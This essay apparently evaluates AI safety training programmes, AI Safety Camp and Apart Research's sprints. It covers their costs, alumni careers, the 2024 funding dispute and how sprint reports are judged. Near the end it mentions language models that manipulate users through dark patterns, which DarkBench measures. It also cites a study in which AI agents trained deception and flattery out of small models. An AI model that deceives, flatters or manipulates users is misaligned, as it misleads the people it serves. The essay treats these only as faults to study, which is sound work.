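Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no experience in AI before the fellowship. Quirke went on to produce five papers, raise $90,000 in grants, and become a research lead at the AI company Martian and a research programme manager at the safety organisation FAR.AI. Someone with no background in the field would be unlikely to produce five papers without some training, so Apart probably made a real difference. Martian hired several other people from Apart for the same new research team, which suggests that one good contact at a company can account for a noticeable share of 30 placements.

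Both stories come from Apart's fundraising material. During its 2025 appeal, Apart said it had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders and regretted not using more of them. The published cases are therefore probably among the best ones. Neither organisation says much about people who tried research and decided against it, although one of the better reasons to attend a sprint is to find out in a weekend, before quitting a job, whether research is a good fit.

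### A sprint site in Bogotá

One of Apart's 2026 sprints had 17 local sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. A political scientist who had never been to a hackathon organised the site in Bogotá. Of the 179 people who applied, 33 came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a report. Most of the 33 had never done AI safety research.

The Bogotá teams produced 11 of the sprint's 216 submissions and won 4 of its 13 prizes and honourable mentions. It helped that Apart had reserved some of the prizes for each region, but the Bogotá reports also did well in the overall scoring, with 6 of the 11 in the top fifth, compared with 2 of the 21 from New Delhi. The Bogotá teams had expert mentors available all weekend, which the organiser believed no other site offered. This may be why they did better, but with one site and 11 reports, the difference could also be due to who took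 part.

The site cost about $3,430, or $104 for each person who came, and Apart paid nearly all of it. That excludes Apart's spending on judging and prizes, and the organiser worked unpaid. Afterwards the organiser held a reunion, talked to participants individually and steered them towards courses and conferences. When the organiser wrote up the event, Apart had not yet chosen teams for its longer programmes, and the organiser was already finding it hard to keep the group going alongside a full-time job.

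## Whether the research is any good

AISC and Apart could both be worth running even if their projects were poor, because people learn from projects that fail. But a badly conceived project takes up months of newcomers' unpaid time and may teach them bad habits. Few people outside the two organisations have published assessments of the finished work. Public debate about AISC mostly concerns who takes part and who leads. The best outside evidence on sprint reports comes from one of the judges.

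### The 2024 case against AISC

When Ellen announced in January 2024 that the camp might not run again, a commenter named Thomas estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to fund it. He asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp and listed several concerns.

He argued that AISC would not attract the best people because MATS had improved for two years and was now more prestigious, and strong candidates could also go straight to residencies at OpenAI or Anthropic. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average. She said the lower bar was deliberate because it lets in people whom MATS misses, some of whom get into MATS later. She estimated that after MATS makes its selections, dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring remain.

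The alumni who go on to MATS are decent evidence that MATS selectors overlook people at first. They may also show that selectors want research experience, which the MATS application form asks about. In that case the camp gives people a credential as well as finding talent. An alumnus of the 2021–22 camp found MATS more useful and thought AISC's projects were weaker, but still wanted funders to support the camp, which by a rough guess cost a fiftieth as much as MATS.

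Thomas also worried that AISC would waste experienced researchers' time. Linsefors replied that it uses hardly any. A project lead writes a plan and then works on it with the team, which she considers much easier than mentoring. This arrangement probably keeps a project moving, but a lead who is new to research can miss the same flaws in an experiment as the rest of the team. Linsefors acknowledged that with more money the organisers could help leads design better projects. She also mentioned a participant in the previous edition who regretted joining and would have learned more by doing something else.

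The camp's fundraiser listed eight papers, only two of them from 2022 or later. One of those appeared in a journal that Thomas considered second-tier, and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. He thought this was poor for a programme whose last completed edition had 52 participants. Lucius Bushnaq, the AISC 6 alumnus who went on to Apollo, replied that eight papers since 2018 had never been a high rate, so it could hardly have fallen much. The camp averaged 1.5 papers a year up to 2021 and one a year in 2022 and 2023 (own calculation), which is too few to show a decline.

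Ellen said that the organisers don't push teams to publish in selective venues, and pointed to about 50 outputs from past camps, including forum posts. He added that most groundbreaking research in AI safety first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. Thomas replied that he valued peer review as a basic check that work is new, clear and meets a minimum standard. Ellen may be right about groundbreaking research, but his point is weak evidence about beginners, whose work needs the check more.

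MATS scholars publish far more than AISC participants. MATS reported that 75% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension had published results in some form and that 57% of these had work accepted at a conference, which is about 43% of the whole group. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told MATS that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. These scholars had passed a much harder selection and worked full-time with established mentors, so the gap doesn't show that AISC is worse at teaching. Still, a funder who mainly wants papers should prefer MATS unless the difference in cost is very large.

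Thomas assessed one AISC project himself, a post on soft optimisation, in which an AI system pursues its goal less than fully so that mistakes in the goal do less damage. He knew the subject, and the post cited his work. He judged it slightly worse than a piece that had taken him nine person-weeks and that he didn't think was quite good enough to publish. He estimated the team's effort at 24 person-weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15, and said they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning about the topic. If the team member is right, the team took about one and a half times as long as Thomas to produce something slightly worse. That's respectable for part-time beginners, though it didn't add much to the field.

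Thomas's better argument was that the camp should be measured by the total value of what its recent alumni had gone on to produce. Arb counted new researchers, but a few researchers produce most of a field's valuable work. Thomas didn't have time to add up that value. Linsefors thought the idea was reasonable but would take a lot more work. She pointed to very successful alumni such as Marius Hobbhahn, and said she was less sure how far they would have got without the camp.

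This argument can also favour AISC. If selectors could recognise outstanding people from their applications, MATS would have most of them and the camp would find very few. If selectors can't, a cheap programme that admits many more people is a sensible way to catch some of those they miss.

Thomas gave little weight to Arb's study because AISC had paid for it. Another commenter added that evaluators feel indebted to whoever pays them, even for a one-off job, and have future clients to think about. Linsefors said she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs. Ellen mostly agreed with the critics and said readers should treat the study with some skepticism. The conflict of interest probably matters more for Arb's choice of what to count than for its count of career changes, which somebody else could repeat.

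### The leads and their plans

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the LTFF, explained in the discussion why he had advised against funding it. He had looked at the project leads and their teams for an upcoming edition, which he thought was the 2023 online one. He was unexcited about almost all of the research directions and thought the leads were much worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them.

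Habryka still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but he didn't rely on that record because the camp now depended more on the quality of its leads. His objection is more serious than most of Thomas's, since he had looked at the plans themselves. It also limits what a funder can learn from Arb's study, because Arb traced people from AISC 4 to 6, and at least the last of those had established mentors.

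Bushnaq had a different impression. He had glanced at the projects for AISC 9, in early 2024, and they seemed no worse on average than those at AISC 6. This surprised him, because established mentors had proposed the AISC 6 projects. He hadn't paid much attention to the 2023 camp, so he and Habryka were judging different editions and could both be right. Having several experts score old project plans without knowing which year each came from would take them a few days and give better evidence than either man's impression.

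Habryka's reaction is partly what one would expect from how Linsefors chose projects. She accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, could reduce risk under some consistent set of assumptions, and wasn't too likely to do harm. She talked with every lead in her part of the programme about why their plan could make a difference to AI risk. In her view, the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, so organisers should let people follow their own ideas. An expert with firm views about which research is promising will dislike most of the projects this policy admits. The policy is worthwhile if a few of the unfashionable projects turn out very well.

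If the policy works as intended, AISC should also cover subjects that other programmes neglect. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of AISC, MATS and two other fellowships, SPAR and Pivotal, and labelled them by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. This comparison can show whether AISC's projects differ from those of the other three programmes, but somebody would still have to read the projects to judge how well the teams did them.

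### Ellen's influence on the camp

In his most personal criticism, Thomas questioned whether Ellen, whose posts on AI risk had drawn harsh reactions, could tell good research from bad. During the fundraiser for AISC 11, Habryka called Ellen's views his main reason for not supporting the camp, and said he would otherwise have considered covering the funding gap himself. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good.

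Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe. His argument, taken largely from the writer Forrest Landry, is that evolution would act on the parts of such a system, favouring whatever helps them persist. A more capable system needs more parts, and the number of ways they can affect one another and their surroundings grows faster than any controller's ability to predict and correct the results, so harmful effects would eventually get past the controller.

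Ellen said that Bushnaq objected during AISC 6 that a superintelligent system could be powerful enough to control any effect that evolution might select, and that neither convinced the other. Thomas was more than 90% confident that Landry's work was crankery, but admitted that he didn't understand Ellen's defence of it. Ellen replied that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument with Landry. Sandberg and two mathematicians later worked at AISC on a formal model of part of it, which would at least give critics something specific to check. Ellen also conceded that he should not have shared some of the posts, because they were too unpolished to guide readers through the reasoning.

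The main question about the camp is how far one organiser's views affect its projects. Linsefors said that each organiser accepts projects independently, that most projects were in her part of the programme, and that Ellen had not accepted any that Linsefors would have rejected. This answers the concern about project selection well, but Habryka was also worried about who applies, having heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join because of Ellen. Linsefors doubted that the effect was significant. AISC 10 received 405 applications, so the camp wasn't short of people, but that number doesn't show whether strong candidates stayed away.

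Robert Kralisch now selects the technical and conceptual projects in place of Linsefors, who vouched for him. Bushnaq thought Kralisch had a good chance of replacing her successfully. The two organisers' roles are therefore still separate, although Ellen's stop/pause projects now make up a larger share of the programme.

### How good sprint reports are

Apart's sprints have attracted little published criticism, and nothing as detailed as the argument over AISC. People may simply expect less of a weekend.

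Judges give each report separate scores from 1 to 5 for how much the work would matter if it succeeded, how soundly the team carried it out, and how clearly they wrote it up. A 3 means solid work for a competent team in a weekend, and Apart expects no more than about 5–10% of projects to earn a 5 on any one score. To get a 3 for soundness, a team has to acknowledge the limitations of its work. Judges also write a critique, which goes to the team without the judge's name.

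*Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging the AI Incident Response Sprint, which Apart held in September 2026 with CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. The sprint had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, eight of which were assigned to Schipper. Apart suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. That is enough time to notice a missing comparison or an inflated conclusion, but hardly enough to rerun a team's code.

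Only two of the eight reports held up, which Schipper considered normal for a weekend event that requires no background in the subject. In the initial scoring, five of the eight got less than a 3 for soundness, but six got at least a 3 for presentation. Readers who judge sprint reports by how professional they look will therefore overestimate their quality. This is one judge's view of a few reports. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share of reports in the whole sprint that held up could be anywhere from about 3% to 65% (own calculation).

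Schipper also checked whether his standards had changed as he read. His average presentation score rose from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four, and he concluded that he had become more lenient by three-quarters of a point. The scores alone don't establish this, because the later reports may have been better written. Shuffling the same eight scores at random would produce a difference of at least 0.75 between the averages of the two halves about half the time (own calculation). His rereading is better evidence, because he decided he had judged two of the first four too harshly.

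Errors of this size matter because Apart has used sprint results to choose teams for longer support, so half a point can decide whether a team gets months of help. More judges per report would make the scores more reliable, but if each judge read eight reports, Apart would need 88 judges to have three people read every entry in a sprint of this size.

### DarkBench and the months after a sprint

Apart's best-known result is DarkBench, which tests language models for dark patterns. Dark patterns are design tricks that manipulate users, such as making a subscription hard to cancel. The machine-learning conference ICLR chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which Apart described to donors as a top 1.8% distinction. The work also earned Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, an invitation to advise the EU's AI Office on tests for manipulation.

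In its appeal, Apart did not tell donors how DarkBench began or how much of it came from a weekend. When a paper takes Apart's usual route, little of the work happens during the weekend. Even if somebody worked through all 55.5 hours of a sprint without sleeping, skipped the Studio, and then did the shortest Apart Fellowship at the minimum hours, more than two-thirds of the work would come after the weekend (own calculation). The invitation to Kran also suggests that Apart's senior staff were closely involved in DarkBench. The paper is therefore weak evidence about sprints, though it is good evidence of what Apart can produce with months of work.

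Few sprint reports lead to peer-reviewed papers. By November 2025, Apart had one peer-reviewed fellowship paper for every 22 sprint reports, and some of those papers may not have started at a sprint. However, Apart Research said that many recent Studio proposals had directly become NeurIPS workshop papers, which means they took weeks of extra work instead of months. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, where Apart had one paper accepted in 2025.

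Apart also highlights one team's critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta uses on its Llama models. The team presented the critique to Meta's staff. Checking an existing test suits a small team with little time, because someone else has already chosen the question and built most of what the team needs.

### Competition from AI researchers

AI systems can now do some of this work too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise ways of training a known fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a small language model. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, in an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could test and revise their ideas, which the people could not, and the agents' result was the best of roughly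 150 attempts. Anthropic therefore presents the study mainly as evidence for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them. Sprint and camp teams can revise their work, so the study doesn't show that they would do worse than the agents. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so a team that spends a weekend trying to raise a score on an existing benchmark probably won't contribute much beyond what its members learn. The study covers only faults that researchers can already measure, and people chose the benchmarks. A short project is more likely to be useful if the team looks for a fault that nobody has measured yet, or checks whether a benchmark measures what its designers think it does.
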